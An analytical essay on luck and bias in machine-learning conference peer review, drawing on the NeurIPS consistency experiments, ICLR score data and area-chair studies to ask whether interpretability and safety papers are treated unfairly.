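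Reviews also make luck hard to recognise, because reviewers have to give reasons. A researcher whose phenomenon report is rejected reads that it lacks a solution and concludes that reviewers only want solutions. But reviewers would also have listed faults in an equally unlucky method paper, such as a missing comparison or too small a gain.

If acceptance depended only on luck, a paper with a 27.4% chance at each conference would have about a 62% chance of getting in within three attempts. A bias against the paper would persist from one conference to the next. Resubmission results don't cleanly separate luck from bias, however, because authors revise between attempts and weak papers also keep failing.

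The critics can accept that luck matters. Random disagreement among reviewers would hurt all kinds of papers about equally, but a small extra penalty for papers without a new method would still lower those papers' acceptance rate. The penalty would mainly affect borderline papers, where a slightly lower score can change the decision. Reviewers at several venues also asked Bowers for much the same thing, which is hard to attribute to chance, although he chose the quotations.

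The history of NLP interpretability is consistent with both views. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many of its researchers "struggled to find an audience" before ACL opened a track for them, so safety researchers are not the only ones who have felt overlooked. But if the track helped, the interpretability researchers' earlier trouble was probably not just bad luck. The field was growing quickly at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the track helped.

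### What the two sides disagree about

1. How much of a decision is chance? The more often a second committee would reverse the first, the less anyone can learn from a single rejection. Critics can accept a lot of randomness and still think that papers without a new method start at a disadvantage.
2. What do area chairs add? Defenders hope that a good area chair will ignore a reviewer's demand for an irrelevant fix. If area chairs mostly follow the scores, they will pass on whatever bias the reviewers have.
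3. Do interpretability and safety papers fare worse? Critics expect lower acceptance rates than for equally good papers in other areas. It is possible that safety papers as a whole do well while phenomenon reports and tool papers do badly.
4. What do the criteria reward in practice? A reviewer who calls a paper "not novel" may have spotted a real duplicate, or may simply mean that it proposes no new technique.
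5. Can the alternatives certify work as well? Forum writers caught the geometry problem, but an employer or official who doesn't know the field can't easily tell a well-checked post from one that nobody has read closely.

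## How much of a decision is chance

NeurIPS has twice measured how much chance affects its decisions by having two separate committees review the same papers. Both times the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The experiments measured the role of chance for submissions in general, not for interpretability or safety papers specifically.

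### The two NeurIPS experiments

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs in 2014. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They split the reviewers randomly into two groups and divided the area chairs by hand so that both groups had the right expertise. Each paper went through the whole review process twice, and its authors replied separately to each set of reviews. Four papers dropped out, and the table compares the results for the other 166 with what would happen if each committee accepted a quarter of them at random.

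| Outcome | Papers in 2014 | Expected from random decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 10 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 62 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 93 |

The committees disagreed about 26% of the papers. If they had decided at random, they would have disagreed about 37.5%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time under random decisions. The estimate of one half is rough because each committee accepted only 43 or 44 papers. Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at 38% to 64%.

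The 26% disagreement rate and the 50% turnover of accepted papers describe the same 43 papers. The disagreement rate is lower because it is a share of all submissions, and both committees rejected most of them.

By 2021 NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions as in 2014, and many people suspected that reviewing had become noisier. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how that year's program chairs repeated the experiment. The chairs again chose 10% of submissions at random. Each got twice the usual number of reviewers and two area chairs, who answered to different senior area chairs. The committees didn't know about the experiment, whereas in 2014 the area chairs had known which papers were duplicates.

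Of the 882 papers still under review when the reviews came out, both committees accepted 99, only one accepted 203, and neither accepted 580. The committees therefore disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with the 35.1% expected if decisions were random. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. Beygelzimer and colleagues saw no sign that decisions had become more arbitrary since 2014.

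Authors withdrew 118 of the 580 papers that neither committee accepted, and these count as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed about 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%. Some authors also put more effort into replying to the committee that gave higher scores. In 50 cases they replied only to that committee, though just two of those papers were accepted.

When one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it only 14.9% of the time (counting withdrawn papers as rejected). A second committee would therefore probably have rejected a typical rejected paper too. That doesn't mean the rejection was deserved, because about 77% of rejected papers would also be rejected again if decisions were random.

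### What the committees disagreed about

Afterwards, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs of the papers on which the two committees had disagreed what the other committee had written. They received responses for 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. Some committees differed over how significant the contribution was. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work, that the other had missed.

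The area chairs had also marked decisions that they wouldn't mind changing. If disagreements involving those decisions count as agreements, the disagreement rate falls to 16%. On 24 papers, however, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

Reviewers also notice different things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to split the public reviews of 298 of the 2021 papers into separate claims, and looked for the same claims in the other committee's reviews. Only 34% of the claims had a match, even counting loose matches. Most papers had seven or eight reviewers across the two committees, but 81% of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer. General judgements, such as calling the techniques incremental, recurred more often (40%) than specific points, such as a missing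 comparison (31%).

NeurIPS accepted all of these papers, and reviewers may agree more about the faults of bad ones. Still, authors evidently can't learn from one set of reviews what the field as a whole objects to.

Some of the noise is reviewer error. Liu and colleagues found that the paper under review contradicted about 18% of the specific reviewer claims they checked. The true figure may be lower, because they had only the final versions of the papers, and authors could have added what a reviewer said was missing after the review.

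*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) covers 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Two independent reviewers agreed about which of two papers was better 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Why greater selectivity makes decisions more arbitrary

Beygelzimer and colleagues found that accepting only clearly excellent papers would probably increase the role of chance in decisions. They estimated the effect of stricter and looser standards from the area chairs' notes on borderline decisions and the choice of papers for talks and "spotlight" presentations.

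| Papers that count as accepted | Acceptance rate (withdrawn papers counted) | Share the other committee would not accept | The same share for random decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All accepted papers except borderline ones | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| All accepted papers | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| All accepted papers plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

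Part of this pattern arises because even two random committees overlap less when they accept fewer papers. But the real committees' agreement also gets closer to chance when they are more selective. At the actual acceptance rate, the share of accepted papers that the other committee would reject is 35% lower than it would be with random decisions, while for talks and spotlights it is only 8% lower. One committee chose 29 papers for talks and spotlights, the other chose 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists.

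This is probably because the best-liked papers are all fairly good, so small differences in taste decide between them. Scores near the top are also unstable within a single committee. According to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), more than 40% of the ICLR papers in the top 5% dropped out of that group when reviewers updated their scores after the authors' replies. Some of this movement isn't chance, because a good reply gives a reviewer a reason to change a score.

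*An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) argues that when a conference has more good papers than places, decisions become subjective, and preferences for certain topics and kinds of paper become entrenched. This is an interpretation, not a measured result, but it explains how selectivity could increase both luck and bias. Accepting more papers might not help much, because in the 2021 data a looser acceptance threshold left the committees' advantage over random decisions at 35%.

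### Splitting a score into quality, bias and noise

Cortes and Lawrence also had about 6,000 reviewer scores from 2014, on a scale from 1 to 10. They modelled each score as a sum of three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$. The paper's quality, $f_i$, is the part of the score that all reviewers share. The reviewer's bias, $b_j$, is how generous or harsh that person is with every paper. The noise, $\epsilon_{ij}$, is how far this reviewer's opinion of this paper differs from the shared opinion.

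The shared part of the scores had a variance of 1.28, reviewers' harshness 0.24, and the subjective part 1.27. Harshness is easy to correct for, so Cortes and Lawrence removed it. The shared part then made up 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about 50%, of the remaining variation, and they concluded that half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective.

That may be too optimistic. An average of three scores should be more reliable than one score, so if half of each score were subjective, the two committees' average scores should have had a correlation of about 0.75, which is 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3). The actual correlation was 0.55, which Cortes and Lawrence say fits their result, but it suggests that only about 30% of the variation in a single score is shared across committees. Their simulation also overestimated agreement, predicting that the committees would have about 63% of their accepted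 papers in common, when they had about half. This could have been a fluke in one experiment, but the much larger 2021 experiment also found about half. Perhaps reviewers on the same committee influence each other, which would make their scores more alike than those of independent reviewers.

The names of the parts can also mislead. The model treats a reviewer's disagreement with the others as noise, but that reviewer may know more about the subject. And if every reviewer marked down papers that had no new method, the model would treat the penalty as low quality, even if the papers were good.

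Cortes and Lawrence warn that consistent decisions aren't necessarily correct. Two committees that accepted papers for having long reference lists would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Since reviewers will make mistakes, it may be better if the mistakes vary, so that no type of paper loses every time. Lawrence concludes in *A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* that "inconsistent errors are better than consistent errors". If the critics of conferences are right, reviewers make consistent errors about the critics' papers.

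### What the scores predicted

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the average score had essentially no correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but real, at 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

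Among accepted papers, two other marks correlated with citations slightly more strongly than the overall score did. The correlation was 0.16 for reviewers' guesses about whether a paper would have a major impact and 0.25 for their confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence partly reflects how clearly a paper is written.

Citations are an imperfect measure of value. Accepted papers also have a narrow range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to see. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) found a much stronger correlation between scores and citations at ICLR, though it fell from 0.58 in 2017 to 0.47 in 2020. Reviewers can still badly misjudge a paper. The most cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 has more citations than all but two of the papers it accepted that year.

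### Authors are not reliable judges either

Much of the case against conferences relies on authors who are sure that reviewers misjudged their papers. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked NeurIPS 2021 authors to predict their papers' chances of acceptance just after submitting them. Although the authors were told that NeurIPS had recently accepted about 21% of submissions, their median prediction was 70%. The conference accepted about 26%. Predictions above 35% had no relationship to whether papers were accepted.

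This kind of overconfidence would produce sincere complaints even if reviewers did nothing wrong. An author who overrates a borderline paper will think it better than many of the accepted papers, and will blame its rejection on incompetence or prejudice.

Rastogi and colleagues also asked people with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. When two people had co-written the same two papers, they disagreed about which was better almost as often, 32% of the time. The 34% figure is therefore weak evidence of reviewer error, and there may be no single correct ranking for reviewers to find.

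The response rate was only about 27%, and authors may have exaggerated their chances in case a reviewer somehow saw the answers. ICML still decided to use authors' rankings of their own papers in 2026 to help identify poor reviews.

### An estimate for ICLR

ICLR has never run an experiment like those at NeurIPS, but it publishes far more data. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how often different reviewers would have changed the decision.

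Huang first assumes that each paper has a hidden quality, which each reviewer perceives with some error and turns into one of the available scores. Fitting this model year by year suggests that quality accounts for 38% to 58% of the variation. Huang then works out how the average and spread of a paper's scores predicted its acceptance. Finally, Huang simulates two new sets of scores for each paper, applies the same acceptance rule to both, and counts how often the decisions differ.

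With two reviewers per committee, the decisions differed for 23% of papers in 2017, the lowest year, and 30% in 2025, the highest. ICLR papers usually had three or four reviewers, and the estimates for committees of that size are 20% to 25%.

Huang checked the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers. The real committees disagreed about 26.6% of papers. Simulated committees of three disagreed about 24.0%, which is within the margin of error. Simulated committees of four, the usual number of reviewers for a NeurIPS paper in 2021, disagreed about only 21.9%, which is outside the margin. The simulation probably makes the committees too consistent, because it leaves out any randomness in the area chair's decision. Adding as much of this randomness as is consistent with the data raises the estimate to 25.7%.

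Huang also checked the simulation against real ICLR scores. For each paper with at least four reviews, Huang randomly divided four of the reviewers into two pairs and applied the acceptance rule to each pair. The pairs disagreed about 29.6% of papers, and the simulation predicted 29.4%. This match is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because Huang had fitted the model to the same scores and both calculations use the same acceptance rule.

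Disagreement between two-reviewer committees rose by about 0.6 percentage points a year. But a growing share of authors withdrew weak papers before a decision, so a higher proportion of the remaining papers were borderline. When Huang included the withdrawn papers, about two-thirds of the rise disappeared, and the rest could easily have been due to chance. The analysis is also exploratory, because Huang registered the plan only after starting to fit the models. Still, the estimates are close to what NeurIPS found by experiment, so ICLR decisions probably involve about as much luck as NeurIPS decisions.

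### What happens over several attempts

If a decent paper has a 40% chance of acceptance at each conference, and each attempt is independent, it has about a 78% chance of being accepted at least once in three attempts. The chance that it is rejected all three times through bad luck alone is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

Real attempts aren't independent, mainly because the paper is largely the same each time. If half of all papers had a 70% chance of acceptance at each conference and the other half had a 10% chance, the average would still be 40%, but about 38% of papers would fail three times, nearly all of them from the 10% group. A paper that had failed three times would have only about a 12% chance on its fourth attempt.

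Authors can improve a paper between submissions, but they don't always fix what reviewers objected to. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) followed 446 resubmissions of ICLR papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns. In 217, the authors had made no visible change related to the concern, and in another 153 they had mostly changed how they discussed it.

Reviewers may also hold an earlier rejection against a paper. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, 2020) tested this in a randomised trial with 133 inexperienced reviewers and 19 papers. Reviewers who knew that a similar venue had rejected a paper tended to underrate it, especially on quality. Anyone can look up old rejections from ICLR. The next conference may also match papers to reviewers differently.

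Schaeffer and colleagues mention a paper by Qi and colleagues on the safety training of language models. NeurIPS rejected it the year before it won a best paper award at ICLR 2025. The paper's senior author said that its key contributions hadn't changed significantly.

Noise in reviewing may keep some good papers out rather than just delay them, because authors don't know how good their papers are and many seem to give up after a rejection. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) looked for 24,900 papers that ICLR had rejected and found no later trace of 71% of them, either as preprints or at other venues. The true share is probably lower, since authors often change a paper's title, which makes it harder to find. ICLR itself later accepted only 280 of the 24,900. In theory, noise should only delay good papers if authors behave as they do in *A System-Level Analysis of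 Conference Peer Review* (2023), which models authors who know how good their paper is and, if it is good enough, resubmit it until a conference accepts it.

### Why luck can't explain a steady gap

Luck can easily explain why a conference rejected a particular paper or a research group had a bad year. But luck averages out over many papers, so it is a poor explanation for a lasting difference between research areas.

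Chance affects an area's acceptance rate less when the area submits more papers. Suppose two areas each submit 400 papers, and every paper has a 27% chance of acceptance. Their acceptance rates will usually be within about 6 percentage points of each other. With only 50 papers each, a gap of up to about 18 points would be unremarkable. Real gaps may be slightly larger, since a few area chairs' tastes can affect many of a small subfield's papers at once. So one year's results for a small subfield mean little, but if it does clearly worse year after year, something other than luck is responsible, perhaps the quality of the papers or the way reviewers judge them.

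A real bias could also go unnoticed by the authors it affects. Suppose that reviewers take half a point off any paper without a new method, and that NeurIPS accepts papers purely on the average of three scores. In Cortes and Lawrence's model, an acceptance rate of 23% would then fall to about 13% for those papers. But one reviewer's opinion typically differs from the shared opinion by about 1.1 points, more than twice the penalty. An author couldn't detect the penalty from three reviews, and only a comparison of many papers could reveal it.

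## How area chairs turn split reviews into decisions

If reviewers do mark down papers without a new method, the area chair is the first person who can correct for it.

People often say that chairs "override" reviewers, but they use the word for three different acts:

1. An area chair recommends the opposite of what most of the reviewers recommended.
2. An area chair chooses among papers with middling scores. The reviewers have left the matter open, so the area chair isn't really overruling anyone.
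3. A senior area chair or program chair reverses the area chair's recommendation, which may itself have agreed with the reviewers.

The evidence is best for the second act and worst for the third.

### How much room the scores leave

Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, calculated the mean score at which an ICLR paper had an even chance of acceptance in each year from 2019 to 2025. They called a paper borderline if it fell within half a standard deviation of that score. Of the 27,142 papers that got a decision, 10,416 (38%) were borderline. The chance of acceptance for these papers rose from about 12% at the lower edge of the range to 86% at the upper edge, so the decision was uncertain mainly near the middle.

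*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) treats ICLR 2026 as if it had accepted the papers with the highest mean scores. In that model, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their score by one step on the rating scale. An area chair who thinks one reviewer was a step too harsh can therefore often justify a different decision without disputing the other reviews.

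Decisions against the reviewers' majority are harder to count. The essay *Area Chairs vs Paper Weights*, which examines public decisions at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, reports that scores predict most outcomes. But chairs also reject some papers most reviewers favoured and accept some most reviewers opposed. The public record usually doesn't show whether the area chair or someone more senior made the decision. A short meta-review doesn't prove that the area chair was careless, since much of the discussion is private.

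### What goes with acceptance when reviewers disagree

*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) covers 23,444 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, excluding 2020, which lacked confidence scores. It groups the papers by mean score into low (below 5), borderline (5 to 6) and high (above 6), and compares the accepted and rejected papers in each group.

The first step was to measure how much reviewers' scores varied. For example, a paper with scores of 5, 5, 6 and 6 has the same mean (5.5) as one with scores of 3, 3, 8 and 8, but the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.25 for the first and 6.25 for the second.

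Among low-scoring papers, the accepted ones had higher variance in their review scores than the rejected ones. Among borderline and high-scoring papers, the accepted ones had lower variance. So disagreement seems to help a paper that would otherwise be rejected and hurt one that would otherwise be accepted. This may be sensible, since a low-scoring paper presumably needs at least one reviewer who likes it, and a high-scoring paper may be rejected because one reviewer found a fatal error that the others missed.

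Reviewers' average confidence was almost the same for accepted and rejected borderline papers, at 3.58 and 3.61 on a scale from 1 to 5. That fits the advice in NeurIPS's *2025 Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* (2025) to judge the quality of a review and not the reviewer's stated confidence, which "may be more a measure of personality". But area chairs don't necessarily ignore confidence. Even if they always sided with the most confident reviewer, the averages could still be the same, because that reviewer could be for or against the paper.

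Tone was more clearly related to the outcome. Jung and colleagues used an off-the-shelf language model to label reviewers' comments as positive, neutral or negative. Among borderline papers with a final decision, ICLR accepted 35.4% of those with mostly positive reviews, 32.6% of those with mostly neutral reviews and 18.8% of those with mostly negative reviews. Area chairs may be reacting to the tone, or to the problems that made the reviewers negative.

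The groups in all of these comparisons cover too wide a range of mean scores. A paper with a mean of 5.9 is much more likely to be accepted than one with a mean of 5.1, and it probably has friendlier reviews too. Some of the apparent effect of tone or variance could therefore come from the mean score. A better test would compare papers with the same mean in the same year.

### How area chairs describe their work

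Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026), in *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, interviewed 27 people who had been area chairs for ICLR. All of them had done the job at least three times, for ICLR or other machine learning conferences. The interviews took place in August and September 2023, before the latest growth in submissions. The researchers emailed 540 former area chairs, and only the 28 who agreed to take part could be interviewed. They are probably more interested in reviewing than most area chairs.

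When reviews conflicted, 18 of the 27 area chairs relied on long, detailed reviews that gave concrete evidence and on reviewers who took part in the discussion. Five relied on the reviewers whose expertise best matched the paper, and 3 used the authors' replies to judge how good the reviews were. Some copied comments into a spreadsheet and sorted them by topic or severity. Sixteen tried to get the reviewers to agree, for example by asking those with extreme views to read the other reviews.

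Turning split reviews into decisions can be difficult because reviewers often disengage after submitting their reviews, according to 22 of the area chairs. Five said that junior reviewers cared too much about novelty and tended to be either too harsh or too generous.

The area chairs differed most in how far they formed their own opinion of a paper. Fourteen drew on their seniority and networks. They tended to review papers themselves, and championed promising ideas they thought would start good discussions at the conference. Others saw evaluating papers as the reviewers' job. They were reluctant to read the papers, and decided by consensus or by whichever argument they found most convincing. Some spent about 10 minutes on each paper and others several hours.

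Five area chairs weren't sure that they should overrule reviewers at all. One asked whether it was still their job to do so when "all the reviewers are wrong". But in its written rules, NeurIPS asked its 2025 area chairs to take "a decisive stand" on borderline papers, which it described as mostly papers that nobody is excited about and nobody has found a major problem with. It also expected them to be familiar with every paper assigned to them, and to read a paper carefully if its reviewers couldn't agree. The interviews, which were mostly about ICLR, suggest that many area chairs do less than this.

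### Who wrote the paper

Area chairs at ICLR aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper, but authors can post a preprint under their own names before the decision. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether this affects borderline papers by comparing papers with the same scores. Papers without an author from a top-25 computer science institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 percentage points lower in one part of the data and 1.6 points lower in the other. The gap was 3.4 points among papers with an early preprint and 0.2 points among the rest.

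The 2019–2025 gap was not statistically significant under a stricter test, but the 2.8-point gap in the 2026 data was. *An Open Review of OpenReview* reported in 2020 that affiliation with well-known institutions influenced area chairs' decisions.

Area chairs see more than the scores, so a gap like this doesn't prove that they hold less prestigious authors to a higher standard. If they did, those authors' accepted papers should have turned out better than other accepted papers with the same scores, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that they had fewer citations. The researchers suggest that area chairs who recognise the authors may use prestige to guess at a paper's quality. Citations are a weak check, since famous institutions also attract more attention.

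This could matter for safety research, some of which comes from small nonprofits that wouldn't appear in a ranking of computer science departments. But it is much smaller than the effect of the scores, and it isn't evidence of how area chairs treat a particular subject.

### Reversals at NeurIPS 2025

Much of the recent anger about chairs concerns NeurIPS 2025, where authors complained that senior chairs had rejected their high-scoring papers. NeurIPS's *2025 Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines* (2025) gave each senior area chair about ten area chairs to oversee. The senior area chairs had a week to review the recommendations, paying special attention to borderline papers and to papers where the area chair disagreed with the reviewers. They then had to be ready to discuss all of these with the program chairs. The guidelines don't mention venue space or a target acceptance rate.

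The NeurIPS program chairs later explained that when reviewers disagreed with each other or with the area chair, the program chairs often looked for agreement between the area chair and the senior area chair. They said many area chairs argued for papers that reviewers disliked, and those papers were often accepted. Other area chairs found serious problems that reviewers had missed, which led the program chairs to reject some highly rated papers. The program chairs also checked many papers whose outcome didn't match their scores, but they didn't have time to check them all.

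They didn't say how many recommendations changed. The only number they gave was 11 cases in which a co-author had been a grossly negligent reviewer. Those were punishments, so they can't be used to estimate how often senior chairs disagreed with area chairs about a paper's merits.

Critics made three main objections:

- **Space:** An anonymous person who claimed to be a senior area chair said that about 400 papers were rejected for lack of room after reviewers and area chairs had approved them.
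- **Quotas:** An area chair complained that a fixed acceptance rate of 20–25% made it pointless for authors to win reviewers over.
- **No right of reply:** Some authors asked why they couldn't respond when an area chair raised a new problem after the discussion.

The program chairs replied that the main track ended up with comfortably fewer papers than the venues could hold, so space played a "negligible" role. They admitted telling senior area chairs about the limit and monitoring it closely. They also said that giving everyone a right of reply fairly would have added weeks to the schedule.

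The reply about space is only partly convincing. Empty places at the end are good evidence that the program chairs didn't have to cut papers to fit the venue. But senior area chairs who had heard about the limit could still have been stricter than usual, which might be why places were left. The acceptance rate is also inconclusive. NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of valid main-track submissions, and another 400 papers would have raised this to 26.4%. Both rates are close to the previous year's 25.8%. Nobody has publicly confirmed the figure of 400.

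The reply about new objections explains why authors couldn't answer them, but it doesn't show that the objections were correct. A senior area chair had to find the evidence convincing, which gives a paper some protection, though less in a small subfield, where both chairs might share the same misunderstanding.

Online complaints also exaggerate how often chairs reject papers that reviewers liked. *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners* (2025) compared posts on Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu with the full ICLR records for 2024 and 2025. The rejected papers that people posted about had average scores between the 80th and 99th percentiles of all rejected papers, presumably because authors with low scores have less to complain about. In Reddit posts about ICLR 2025, rejected papers had a slightly higher average score (6.53) than accepted ones (6.45).

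Tool papers in the datasets and benchmarks track went through a somewhat different process. According to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), scores there tend to be higher and closer together, partly because a dataset is rarely "technically incorrect" as a method can be. The chairs therefore asked senior area chairs to rank the papers they oversaw. For papers scoring below the track average of 4.25, the senior area chairs also had to describe the merits in detail.

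This means a useful dataset with low scores can still be accepted if someone is willing to write the case for it. The track chairs also recognised that a dataset for a small research area might be as valuable as one for a popular problem. They did not publish how many low-scoring papers were accepted because of the rankings.

### The ICLR 2026 leak

ICLR 2026 had to rely on its area chairs far more than planned. Midway through the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview to collect and release the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. The program chairs soon heard of threats, harassment, attempted collusion and reviewers who felt pressured to change their scores.

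The flaw had existed for three weeks, since the start of the author response period, so the program chairs couldn't trust any score that had changed since then. ICLR reset every score to what it had been before the authors replied, stopped the discussion, and gave each paper a new area chair. The new area chairs had to work out what would probably have happened if the discussion had continued normally. They could use the existing discussion, and they got extra time.

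An author who had persuaded a sceptical reviewer to raise a score therefore lost the increase. The decision on the paper then depended on whether a new area chair read the exchange and found it as persuasive as the reviewer had.

The program chairs say that the overall relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years, and take this as a sign that the approach worked. The similarity suggests that the new area chairs, as a group, didn't abandon the scores or become much harsher. But it doesn't show that they made the same decisions as the original area chairs would have. In 2014, the two NeurIPS committees accepted almost the same number of papers but disagreed about 26% of the papers they both reviewed.

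The reset wasn't an experiment either, because it applied to every paper at once and so had no comparison group. The original area chairs had presumably not made most of their recommendations yet. ICLR hasn't said how often the new area chairs went against the majority of reviewers, or whether the results differed by subject.

The leak also makes the 2026 result on prestige harder to interpret. Area chairs could have learned an author's identity from the leaked data even if there was no preprint. The 2026 scores also left out any improvement after the authors' replies, so papers with equal scores may have differed more than usual by the time of the decision. If authors at top institutions wrote better replies, for instance, some of the 2.8-point gap could be due to them.

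### The NeurIPS 2026 pilot

This year NeurIPS tried to make area chairs more involved and more accountable. The main change is that they now write a meta-review before authors reply. Most of these meta-reviews should list the objections that will decide the outcome. The others tell authors that the paper is likely to be accepted, or likely to be rejected unless the reviewers have badly misunderstood it.

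NeurIPS describes the early meta-review as effectively "a promise to the authors". Under its handbook, area chairs should be ready to accept a paper if the authors successfully answer all the listed questions, though area chairs still judge whether the answers are good enough. The early meta-review partly addresses the 2025 complaint about late objections, because area chairs must now name the important ones while authors can still reply. But it also makes area chairs take a position on a split paper before hearing from the authors, and an area chair who has listed "no proposed solution" as a critical flaw may be reluctant to drop it later.

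The second change is a set of penalties. Area chairs who have submitted papers can't see the reviews of those papers until they finish their meta-reviews, or until two days before the response period ends. Program chairs can also reject the submissions of an area chair who does very poor work despite help, or ban that person from future conferences. These penalties should discourage ten-minute decisions, but they can't give area chairs expertise in an unfamiliar subject.

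The third change may matter more for interpretability and safety. NeurIPS tries to give each area chair papers from a single subject, and to group senior area chairs with area chairs in the same field. It also planned for area chairs to discuss and agree on standards for their part of the field before papers came in. An interpretability paper is then more likely to reach an area chair who has handled many like it. But if the area chairs for a small subject agree on a bad standard, they will apply it to nearly all of its papers.

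NeurIPS sent out its 2026 decisions in September, but it doesn't seem to have published any results from the pilot.

### Would discretion help an unusual paper?

Compared with accepting papers purely by mean score, an area chair's discretion can only help papers below the cutoff and only hurt those above it. An unusual paper that reviewers tend to mark down will more often be below the cutoff, so its authors have little to lose and should generally want an area chair with strong opinions. Jung and colleagues' results on variance are consistent with this, since reviewer disagreement was associated with acceptance only for low-scoring papers.

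But the area chair has to be willing to use that discretion. Arous and colleagues found that about half of the area chairs they interviewed championed papers, and the true share is probably lower because of who volunteered. An area chair who waits for consensus is bad for a paper that two reviewers love and two dislike. Discretion also probably doesn't help all unusual papers equally. A report of surprising model behaviour might well find a champion because it tends to start a good discussion at a conference, while a carefully built code library probably has a harder time.

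The preference for long, detailed reviews could also work against these papers. For example, a reviewer from outside the subfield might write two pages about a phenomenon report, asking for a new method, three more baselines and a larger benchmark, while an interpretability researcher writes five sentences saying that the effect is real, new and important. An area chair who trusts detail over expertise will side with the first reviewer. In the interviews, trusting detail was more than three times as common as trusting expertise.

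None of this evidence is specific to interpretability or safety. Neither Jung and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues report separate results for these subjects, and the interviews weren't about them. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) does find that ICLR accepts papers with the same score at different rates depending on their topic, but the difference alone can't show why.

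A researcher could fill much of this gap with ICLR's public records by matching each interpretability or safety paper that had split reviews to a method paper with the same scores from the same year, then comparing the decisions. They could also read the meta-reviews to count how often area chairs dismissed reviewers' requests for a new method and how often they repeated them as a reason for rejection. For NeurIPS, only the organisers could do this properly, because most rejected papers stay hidden and outsiders can't see which recommendations a senior chair reversed.

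## Whether interpretability and safety papers fare worse

Nobody seems to have published a reliable acceptance rate for interpretability or safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The closest figures give little sign that either subject fares badly. In 2024, ICLR accepted papers in the broad area that included safety at about its average rate, and interpretability papers have done at least as well as others at language-processing conferences. But phenomenon reports could fare worse without it showing in figures for whole subjects, and those figures exclude papers that researchers decided not to submit.

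### Acceptance by topic at ICLR

The largest study, *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, covers 50,289 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026. Binyan Xu and colleagues used software to sort the papers into overlapping topics by the words in their titles and abstracts. They calculated an acceptance rate for each of 146 topics with at least 250 papers, counting papers withdrawn after review as not accepted.

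The overall rate was 30.4%, and topics ranged from 18.3% for one labelled "recognition" to 46.0% for radiance fields, a way to reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs. Luck can't explain all of this variation. If topic made no difference, about 7 of the 146 topics would still differ from the overall rate by a statistically significant amount. Xu and colleagues found 59, and 19 of them passed the strictest correction for testing so many topics at once.

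The topics they single out include medical imaging (low acceptance rate) and robot manipulation (high), but not interpretability or safety. The closest is probably reducing "hallucinations", the false statements that language models make up. ICLR accepted 28.7% of the 108 papers on this in 2026, almost the same as the overall rate of 28.5%. In 2025 it accepted 41.0%, compared with 32.2% overall, but there were only 39 papers.

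A topic's acceptance rate can also change quickly. The rate for papers about learning on graphs was 4.9 points above ICLR's average in 2024 and 5.9 points below it in 2026. Being in fashion seems to help a topic too. Ten fast-growing topics had an average rate of 32.5% in 2026, compared with 24.6% for ten established topics that were growing slowly or shrinking. Safety has grown quickly, so fashion probably helps it at the moment.

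An older analysis, *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021), found an even wider range of acceptance rates among ICLR 2020 submissions, from 10.53% to 53.33%. Papers on fooling a model without access to its internals, a subject close to safety, had the highest rate. But the groups at both extremes may have been tiny, since 8 acceptances out of 15 would give 53.33% and 2 out of 19 would give 10.53%.

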